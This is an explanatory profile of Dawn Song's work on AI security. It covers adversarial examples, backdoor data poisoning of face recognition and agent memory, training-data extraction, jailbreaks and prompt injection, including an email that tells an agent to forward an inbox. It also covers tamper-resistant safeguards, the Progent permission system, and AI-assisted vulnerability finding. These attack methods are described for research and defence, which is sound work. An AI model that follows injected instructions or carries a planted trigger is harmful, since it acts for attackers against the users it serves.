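# Dawn Song on AI security, frontier cyber risk and evidence-based AI policy

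## Who is Dawn Song, and how did she come from computer security to AI safety?

Dawn Song is a Chinese American computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She became known for her work in software security, finding flaws in programs and detecting attacks on them, and for about the last decade she has applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. Her AI work includes attacks on machine-learning models, CyberGym (a test of how well AI agents can reproduce known software flaws) and a 2024 proposal for basing AI policy on scientific evidence. Nearly all of it is joint work with students and colleagues. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a MacArthur Fellowship and more than ten test-of-time and best-paper awards in its profile *Dawn Song*, and describes her as the most cited scholar in computer security.

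Her recent work often refers to frontier AI and AI agents. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the agents built on them. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a database, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

### From worms to neural networks

Song's first degree was in physics, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. She earned a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University in 1999 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, taught at Carnegie Mellon for five years, and returned to Berkeley in 2007.

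In a 2005 paper that 机器之心 singles out as a classic of the field, Song and her student James Newsome presented dynamic taint analysis as a way to catch attacks on ordinary commercial software. The technique labels all data from untrusted sources, such as the network, and tracks the labels through memory as the running program copies the data and computes with it. It raises an alarm if labelled data ends up somewhere an outsider should never control, such as the address of the next instruction. It doesn't need the program's source code and can detect attacks that haven't been seen before.

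In the same period, Song began working on machine learning and on attacks against it. In 2005 Newsome, Brad Karp and Song published Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise internet worms (programs that spread themselves between machines) even when each copy looked different. A year later the same three published *Paragraph*, which showed how to defeat Polygraph. Whoever writes a worm also creates much of the data that the defender's system learns from. *Paragraph* showed that an attacker could put misleading features in those samples to prevent the system from learning an accurate detector, or badly delay it, even if every sample was correctly labelled. This was an early case of what researchers now call data poisoning, more than a decade before large language models.

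She also applied neural networks to the older problem of analysing compiled software. Compilers turn readable source code into machine instructions and discard much of its structure, so an analyst who has only the binary must first work out where each function begins and ends. In 2015 Richard Shin, Song and Reza Moazzezi trained recurrent neural networks to do this. In 2017 Xiaojun Xu, Song and others trained a network to turn each function's flow of control into a list of numbers, so that the same source code compiled for different processors gives similar lists. An analyst who knows one flawed function can then search for similar lists to find the same flaw in other devices' firmware. In 2016 Song's team was one of seven finalists in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws with no human help.

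By then image recognition worked well enough for cars to depend on it, and her group turned to fooling it, for instance with stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign. This was only partly a change of field, because she was asking much the same question about a new target, namely what an attacker could do to it.

### The security habit of mind

A security analysis begins with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For an AI system, this includes whether the attacker can see the model's parameters or only send it questions, and whether they can plant text in a web page that an agent will read. Every system is secure against some attackers, so calling one secure is meaningless without a threat model.

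The second habit is to assume an adversary who adapts. Ordinary machine-learning tests draw examples from a fixed collection and report an average, which is sensible when nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures. An attacker looks for the one input in a million that fails and sends only that. A defence may therefore stop every published attack and still offer little protection, since the next attacker will have read about the defence too. Song, Warren He, Nicholas Carlini and others demonstrated this in 2017. They took defences that each combined several weaker ones, which were meant to be hard to beat all at once, and designed attacks against the whole combination. The combinations were not much harder to beat than their parts.

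In a lecture at Berkeley in December 2024, Song argued for bringing this habit to AI safety. She distinguished AI safety, which concerns harm a system might do to the world around it, from AI security, which concerns harm that outsiders might do to the system, and argued that safety now depends on security. A model that refuses a plain request for help with a crime but can be tricked into helping is not safe. Attackers have followed every new technology and sometimes led its development. They have more to gain as AI controls more systems, and misuse does more damage as AI becomes more capable.

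The argument is persuasive for misuse and for agents that read untrusted material. It applies less well to harms that involve no attacker, such as a model getting a diagnosis wrong. A determined analyst can also use worst-case thinking to make anything look dangerous. The usual corrective is to consider marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing tools make possible. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock and a library book explains it equally well, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

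### Measuring what models can do

A second strand of her work concerns measurement, and much of it came through Dan Hendrycks, whom Song and Jacob Steinhardt advised as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The three, with others, published four widely used tests in 2020 and 2021. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest GPT-3 model of the time scored about 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. MATH contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the first models tested solved fewer than 7 percent of them. APPS contains 10,000 programming problems in plain English and checks each model's code against test cases. The ETHICS dataset asks models to predict human judgments about everyday situations involving justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. It tests knowledge of moral opinion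 but not whether a model acts on it. These tests are now mostly outdated. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, lists MMLU-Pro (a harder revision of MMLU) and MATH-500 (a sample from MATH) as legacy evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm still uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual descendant of MMLU, as a supplementary test, but neither APPS nor ETHICS appears among its current or retired tests.

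Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Several others from Song's circle have also become influential. David Brumley, her doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, led the company that won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Carlini, her co-author on the 2017 attacks, became one of the researchers best known for breaking AI defences and moved to Anthropic in 2025. Bo Li, once a postdoctoral researcher with Song, later founded a company with her. 机器之心 reports that people in the field compare her laboratory to Whampoa, the academy that trained a generation of Chinese army officers.

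### Berkeley RDI and the agents course

Song co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), a campus-wide centre whose name reflects her two interests of the late 2010s, trustworthy AI and blockchains. In 2018 she co-founded Oasis Labs, a start-up that used blockchain technology to protect personal data. RDI has reached the most people through a free online course.

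The first edition, *Large Language Model Agents*, ran from September to December 2024 as a Berkeley class with public lectures. Song taught it with Xinyun Chen, a former doctoral student of hers then at Google DeepMind, and by the organisers' count more than 15,000 people registered. The course began with how language models reason, then covered software frameworks for building agents and their uses in programming, business and robotics, and ended with safety. Most of the lecturers built such systems professionally. They included Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind on reasoning, Shunyu Yao of OpenAI on the history of agents, Jim Fan of Nvidia on robots, and Ben Mann of Anthropic on measuring agents' capabilities. An advanced edition in spring 2025 concentrated on reasoning, planning, code and mathematical proof. In it, Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind lectured on AlphaProof, a system that proves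 olympiad problems. A third edition, *Agentic AI*, followed that autumn.

A hackathon accompanied the first edition of the lectures, and a larger contest, AgentX, accompanied the second. In August 2025 RDI also held an Agentic AI Summit on the Berkeley campus. The third edition's contest, AgentX–AgentBeats, had a first phase for building tests for agents and a second for building agents to take them. That order reflects a view Song's group has held since MMLU, that the field improves at whatever it can measure.

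### Agents' Last Exam

RDI's largest attempt to act on that view, *Agents' Last Exam*, appeared in June 2026 with Song as senior author. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems keep beating celebrated tests but have had a muted economic effect in many professions. They blame the tests, which rarely include the kind of job that takes a professional days.

Their benchmark has 1,490 tasks (press reports said more than 1,500) in 55 industries drawn from the US government's classification of occupations. More than 250 experts helped develop it, many by submitting projects they had already completed at work. Tasks include laying out a circuit board from a schematic, extracting a company's accounts from its annual filing and finding out why a payment service keeps failing. The agent gets a virtual computer with the professional software installed, and a program checks its work against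 a reference answer the agent cannot see. Many tasks also have a gate, a requirement the agent must meet to score anything on the task. For example, the agent scores zero if the path it plans for a cutting tool collides with the workpiece.

Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that a program could not check. They would accept "reproduce this particular game" but not "design a role-playing game with monsters", because a script can send the same key presses to the original and the copy and compare the results. As a precaution that security researchers would recognise, they also published only about a tenth of the tasks and plan to rotate the public set, so that developers cannot train on the answers.

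The June scores were low. The best configuration, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24 percent of the public tasks and none of the hardest 38. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Because the agent lacked specialist knowledge, it tended to improvise a script where an expert would have used the proper software.

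Scores were higher five months later. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, which is run by Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark. It scored 45.9 percent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent each and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not yet listed. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, fewer than in June, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 30.3 percent on the same 122 tasks, which suggests that most of the gain is real. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4 percent. If a full pass counts as full marks, it earned an average of nearly 60 percent of the credit on the tasks it failed.

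How much Agents' Last Exam shows about the economy is disputed. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, points out that the exam attaches no labour time or price to its tasks. The complaint is fair, because the exam is meant to track economic value and a pass rate can't be converted into money without one or the other. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to the exam's breadth, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that a test of frontier models should concentrate there too. They have a competing benchmark to promote, and their objection depends on what the test is for, since someone who wants to know which occupations agents will reach next needs the breadth.

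"The goal is not to replace humans," Song told Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*; she wants agents to help people do such work better. The paper warns, however, that agents may disrupt entry-level jobs for graduates much as automation disrupted manual work.

### Virtue AI and Meta

In 2024 Song founded Virtue AI with three other researchers, including Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo. Drawing on her academic specialty, the company sold businesses automated red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points) and guardrails that check an AI system while it runs.

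Meta hired much of Virtue AI's team in late June 2026. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, which drew on an internal memo, reported that Song, Li, Koyejo and other staff were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Song and Li would report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's fundamental research lab. Song became a vice-president of AI research. According to Chow, she announced on X that she would help shape Meta's safety and security efforts. Meta hired the staff without buying the company, which the network-security firm Fortinet bought in August.

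The arrangement lasted about three months. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn’t work out as planned," a spokesperson told her. 전 (2026), in the Korean article *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, adds that Meta attributed the split to clashing work styles and said its work on safety and alignment would continue. 전 names Song among the people Meta had recruited but does not list individual departures, so she probably left too, but this is not confirmed.

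She seems to have kept her Berkeley posts after the episode. In June, days after the appointment, Chow described her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of RDI, and 전 gave her the same two titles in October.

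## How can AI models and agents be attacked, and how well do the defences hold?

Song's research on attacking neural networks began with image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list. The same ideas later carried over to language models and then to agents, where a successful attack can make an agent send an email or move money.

### Fooling image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a second image x* such that

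f(x*) ≠ y and d(x, x*) ≤ B,

where d measures how far apart the two images are and B is the largest change the attacker will accept. In a targeted attack the first condition becomes f(x*) = t, where t is a label the attacker has chosen in advance. Attackers usually fold both conditions into one quantity and let an optimiser reduce it step by step. For a targeted attack, that quantity is

λ·d(x, x*) − log p(x*),

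where p(x*) is the probability the network gives to label t, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping the change small.

The optimiser needs to know how each pixel affects the output, which normally requires the network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters. The attack can still work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool the attacker's own network also fools someone else's. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured this on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. After the images were altered to fool one network, the other networks classified only 5 to 39 percent of them correctly. Targeted attacks rarely transferred,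 with a second network giving the attacker's chosen label to at most 4 percent of images.

Liu and colleagues found that the region around an image within which a network still labels it correctly had roughly the same shape in different networks. The edges of these regions lay close together, so a change large enough to push the image out of one usually pushed it out of the others, and the attack transferred. This happened even though the gradient, the direction of change that raises a network's error fastest, was nearly perpendicular from one network to the next. One network also had a small hole inside its correct region. An image that lands in the hole fools only that network, which may partly explain why very small changes transferred badly.

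This is also why attacking an ensemble helps. The attacker replaces p(x*) with a weighted average of several networks' probabilities, so an image can no longer succeed by exploiting one network's quirks. When Liu and colleagues built untargeted images against four of their networks, the fifth classified at most 6 percent correctly, even though the pixel changes were smaller than before. The network left out now gave between 11 and 46 percent of targeted images the attacker's label. They also sent images to Clarifai, a company selling image recognition, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the targeted images built against the ensemble, 76 percent drew labels irrelevant to the true content, and 18 percent drew labels close to the attacker's target, compared with 2 percent for images built against a single network.

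Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the attack to real objects. To make stickers on a road sign work from many distances and angles, they minimised the average error over many photographs and simulated views of the sign. They confined the change to a mask shaped like graffiti, since the stickers can't alter the background, and penalised colours a printer couldn't reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their first classifier classified it as "speed limit 45" in every laboratory photograph, taken at 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour. On a second classifier, the attack worked in 80 percent of laboratory conditions and 87.5 percent of drive-by frames.

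These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the targeted success rates averaged 70 and 60 percent. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, using data the team had shared. Song and her co-authors replied that their study concerned only classifiers, and that an improved version of the method did fool a detector. The added risk on real roads is probably modest because a vandal can already steal a stop sign, although people notice a missing sign more easily than a few stickers.

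Models also fail badly with no attacker present. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected ordinary photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, discarded every image that a standard network classified correctly, and picked clear ones from the rest by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2 percent of the final 7,500 unmodified images correctly. People scored about 90 percent on the same set, and ordinary classifiers usually score 90 percent or more on standard images of the same classes. The networks often relied on background or texture. For example, they associated snow with shovels, and labelled successive frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Because Hendrycks and colleagues selected images that a network had misclassified, the 2 percent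 score does not estimate everyday accuracy. But networks that were not used in the selection also misclassified the images, so different networks share these weaknesses.

### Why combined defences failed

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers had broken most of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on three combinations of defences.

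The first defence, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the results differ too much. The second combines several classifiers, each trained on labels that attackers tend to confuse. The third combines three separately designed detectors. Feature squeezing's designers had reported 99.74 percent detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers who did not know the defence was there.

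Warren He and colleagues instead assumed an adaptive attacker, who includes the defence in the quantity the optimiser minimises, so that the search accepts only images that fool the classifier and avoid detection. This attack beat feature squeezing on every image they tried. On the digits, combining feature squeezing's two parts forced the attacker to make changes 23 percent larger than the better part did alone. On small colour photographs, the combination was easier to beat than the better part alone. Combining the three detectors raised the necessary change by about 60 percent, but people still couldn't see it.

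Much of the result is due to attacks transferring between detectors. Images built to evade one of the three detectors also evaded another in 18 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the pair, so the detectors were not independent barriers. The experiments used small images and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which many real attackers lack.

### Planting and stealing training data

An attacker who can't alter a model directly may still be able to alter its training data. Song's 2006 work on worm detectors had already exploited this, and *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied it to face recognition. The attack aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker adds a few images falsely labelled as, say, an employee who can open every door in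 the building. Someone who later shows the camera the trigger gets that employee's access.

Earlier poisoning studies often assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the training data, around 20 percent in some cases. Chen and colleagues needed 5 poisoned samples among about 600,000 when the trigger was one particular face image. When the trigger was something different people could wear, such as reading glasses, about 50 samples gave a success rate above 90 percent. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The system still performed normally on ordinary faces, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

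Information can also leak the other way, from the training data out through the model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a way to measure this. A developer plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training text, for example "The random number is 281265017". After training, the developer ranks every number that could have filled the gap by how likely the model finds it. The canary's exposure is then

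exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. If the true number ranks first, the second term is log₂ 1 = 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. Someone guessing blindly would need half a billion guesses on average, while someone with access to the model would need one. If the true number ranked about 1,000th, the exposure would be 20 bits, and if it ranked in the middle of the list, the exposure would be 1 bit. In the experiment, the planted number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

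The model was smaller than its training text, so it could not have stored everything. Excessive training was not the cause either, since exposure peaked at about the point where the model performed best on new text. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that finishes sentences in emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too little to extract it. Common remedies such as stopping training early did not solve the problem. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can influence the model much, did solve it but made the model somewhat less accurate.

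In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether they could recover training data from GPT-2. They picked 1,800 outputs that looked memorised, and over 600 proved to be word-for-word training text, including one person's name, address and phone number. Larger versions of the model leaked more than smaller ones. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 of queries.

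### From chatbots to agents

Language models brought a new kind of attack called the jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a large evaluation that Song co-wrote, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, privacy, fairness and other measures. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. Both models are long out of date, but the finding is still a useful warning against assuming that a more capable model is safer.

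Attackers can also target an agent's memory. Many agents look up past cases before acting. They convert the user's request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the stored cases with the closest embeddings. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few false cases in that store, each containing a trigger phrase and a harmful action. They optimised the phrase so that any request containing it would have an embedding close to those of the planted cases and far from those of genuine ones. The agent then retrieves the planted cases and tends to imitate them, so the attack works without retraining the model.

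The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and one that handled health records, and poisoned less than 0.1 percent of each agent's store. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1 percent. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80 percent, but its introduction reports that the agent retrieved the planted cases 82 percent of the time and that the attack succeeded from end to end 63 percent of the time. The lower figure is the better guide to actual harm. The attack is also limited in practice because the trigger has to appear in the user's request, so the attacker must write the request or get someone else to include the phrase.

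More recent work drops that requirement. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies an attack in which the attacker alters only a result that a tool returns to the agent, not the user's requests or the memory software. When the session ends, the agent saves a record of what happened, including the poisoned content. The agent can retrieve that content in a later session while working on a different task, long after the altered web page or email has gone.

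*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, a 2025 paper by Guo, Potter, Song and colleagues, uses the term "hybrid system" for a foundation model joined to conventional software, a category that includes agents. An attacker can compromise the model through the conventional software, for instance by breaking into a database that the model relies on. They can also use the model to attack the software, for instance by tricking the model into writing a database command that deletes records. Securing each half separately is not enough, because the conventional software may treat the model's output as coming from a trusted insider.

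Prompt injection is the most common attack on AI agents. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) traces this to agents' tendency to confuse data with instructions. It notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

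Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so even if its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, someone else can train the refusals away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), also co-written by Song, proposes simulating that tampering during training and adjusting the parameters until the safeguard survives. The researchers used the method both to withhold knowledge useful for weapons and to preserve refusals, and reported that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. They wrote that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered.

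Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and others later re-examined safeguards of this kind and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat them. Like the image defences of 2017, the method had withstood the attacks its designers tried. It may still make misuse harder, but a developer who releases dangerous knowledge in an open model shouldn't rely on it.

### Limiting what an agent may do

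Another approach is to limit the damage when an attacker does fool the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The system sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to a colleague on Slack, but one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A language model writes rules based on the user's request that allow reading email and posting to that colleague. The rules don't allow sending email, and Progent blocks any tool call that matches no rule, so the inbox isn't forwarded even if the agent tries to follow the hidden instruction.

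Agents often learn partway through a task that they need another tool, so the language model can propose new rules. An attacker could try to exploit that too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones forbade. If they would, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

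Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent's model | Test | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Detectors that try to spot injected text did much worse on AgentDojo, with many false alarms and misses. One of them was DataSentinel, which Song also co-wrote.

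The main results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. That makes the results more impressive, but they are not evidence for the solver's guarantee, which only matters when someone can refuse an expansion. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, written before the agent had read anything hostile. Those rules alone cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

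*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections: Progent covers only tool calls, so an attacker can still corrupt what the agent tells its user; its guarantees are only as good as its rules; and a hostile tool result may lead it to loosen those rules. The solver check addresses the third objection, provided that whoever approves expansions is paying attention. The first two still hold, and Shi and colleagues concede much of both. They add that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as one that steers a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a newer benchmark, focuses on injections close to the agent's real task, where rules about tools are likely to help least.

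The table also gives some idea of how much the models themselves have improved. Without added defences, Claude Sonnet 4 fell for about a sixth as many AgentDojo attacks as GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the strongest agents of late 2026 may well do better. But a low rate on a fixed set of attacks can still leave an agent exposed. If each injection had a 6.8 percent chance of working and the chances were independent, an attacker who planted 15 would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With Progent's 0.5 percent, that chance would be about 7 percent. Some researchers doubt that better training will ever remove this vulnerability, as the title of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests. If they are right, agents with access to anything valuable will continue to need outside limits on what they can do.

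## Will frontier AI help cyberattackers more than defenders?

AI agents can also attack and defend ordinary software. They can search programs for vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can use, and write code to exploit them or patches to fix them. In a 2025 paper on the cybersecurity landscape, Guo, Song and colleagues predicted that these abilities would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but that this might later reverse.

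### Why attackers might gain first

The prediction starts from what the paper calls equivalence classes, which are capabilities that help both defenders and attackers. A company can use a tool that finds vulnerabilities to repair its code, and a criminal can use the same tool to find a way into it. A model that can write patches and test cases can also write malware and exploits.

Equivalence classes don't favour either side by themselves, because a tool that helps both equally doesn't change the balance between them. The prediction depends on differences in how well each side can use the tool. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also tolerate errors, since a failed attack does them little harm and they can adjust it or try it on any of a million other machines. An agent that succeeds one time in fifty is therefore already useful to an attacker,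 though it is far too unreliable to patch a hospital's computers.

Attackers also benefit from delays in patching. An organisation has to test a patch, resolve conflicts with other software and roll it out before the patch protects its machines. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. In the meantime, attackers can study the published patch, work out which flaw it removes and attack machines that don't have it yet. The paper's review of 183 publications found uses of AI in most stages of attack, and in finding flaws and detecting intrusions, but no work on using AI to deploy patches.

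The premise that attackers need only one way in is the weakest of these. An intruder usually has to take many more steps after getting in, and a defender who notices any of them may be able to stop the attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with nobody defending it. The model completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. Guo and colleagues accept that layered defences reduce the attackers' advantage, but think building them will take time.

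They also give a simple economic model. If an attack costs C, succeeds with probability p and gains V, the attacker's expected profit is pV − C, so the attacker goes ahead only if p is greater than C/V. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 2 percent chance of gaining $5,000, which is an expected gain of $100. If AI cuts the cost of the attack from $200 to $20, targets that weren't worth attacking become profitable even though the attack is no more likely to succeed. A thousand such attempts would cost $20,000 and gain about $100,000.

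The defender in the model pays D for protection and keeps paying only while pV + D is less than V, the loss from having no protection. This assumes that an unprotected system would certainly lose everything. Since many unprotected systems escape attack, real defenders would stop paying sooner than the model implies. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that, in the early years, an extra dollar of attack spending raises p by more than an extra dollar of defence spending lowers it. Guo and colleagues infer this from the asymmetries but did not measure it, so the mathematics clarifies the argument but adds no evidence for it.

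They give several reasons why the balance may later shift toward defenders. Developers could give defenders the strongest models first. AI could write patches and check them automatically, which would shorten the delay. As defenders find and remove flaws, the remaining ones become more expensive to find, until many attacks are no longer profitable. Better law enforcement could also make the consequences of getting caught more serious. However, AI searches are partly random, so attackers and defenders who scan the same program may find different flaws, and a defender could fix hundreds without fixing any that an attacker has found.

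A revised version of the paper added a survey of experts recruited through the researchers' professional networks. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. On a scale from 0 (only attackers benefit) through 50 (parity) to 100 (only defenders benefit), the average forecast was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 21 and 26 points, and about 29 percent of respondents expected defenders to gain more even in the first two years. The survey shows that the paper's view is common among people in the field, but such a small sample of the researchers' own contacts is only weak evidence that the view is correct.

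### BountyBench and CyberGym

Song has helped build two benchmarks that measure these abilities. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 real bug bounties, which are rewards that developers pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most of the flaws are in web applications. Agents try to detect, exploit or patch a flaw. A patch counts if the program still works and a human-written exploit no longer does.

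Guo and colleagues report that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5 percent of the flaws in BountyBench, while the best agents patched more than 90 percent. The higher patching rate may overstate the defenders' advantage. On SecCodePLT, which tests patches by generating many hostile inputs, top agents succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, so some of the BountyBench patches may have stopped one exploit without removing the underlying flaw. Defenders also have to install a good patch on vulnerable machines before it protects them.

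*CyberGym* (2025), by Zhun Wang and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. They come from a Google service that does fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The agent gets the program's source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept, an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. This makes scoring objective, but it limits the test to flaws that cause a detectable crash, and turning a crash into a working attack takes further work.

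According to the paper, the agents also found 34 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers) and 18 incomplete earlier patches. In a November talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) gave the number of zero-days as 35 and said that finding one often cost only a few dollars, even though fuzzers had been testing the same programs for years.

Scores on the known flaws have risen quickly. Song gave the first three figures below. A results page also titled *CyberGym* lists the next three, and the wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark* gives the score of Microsoft's MDASH system from May 2026.

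| System | Tries per flaw | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | about 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | about 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 83% |
| Microsoft MDASH | not stated | 88% |

The 30-try result shows that some flaws were much harder for Sonnet 4.5 to reproduce than others. If the model had an independent 28 percent chance of reproducing each flaw on every try, it would fail all 30 tries on only about one flaw in 19,000. It actually failed on about a third of them, so more tries of the same kind would probably have helped little. Opus 4.6, released about four months later, matched the 30-try score with a single try. Attackers and defenders who can make only a few attempts can therefore get similar results by waiting for the next model.

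CyberGym now has little room left to distinguish the best systems. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the idea to the whole process, from discovering a flaw to patching it. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prescribed route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

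Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, so Song's group launched the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory in 2025, an open platform where researchers can track AI's cyber abilities continuously. It can give early warning of a new ability, but the scores alone can't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit. That depends on who gets the models first and how quickly people install patches.

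### How the forecast has held up

The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of these firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms bar from using its models, over the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

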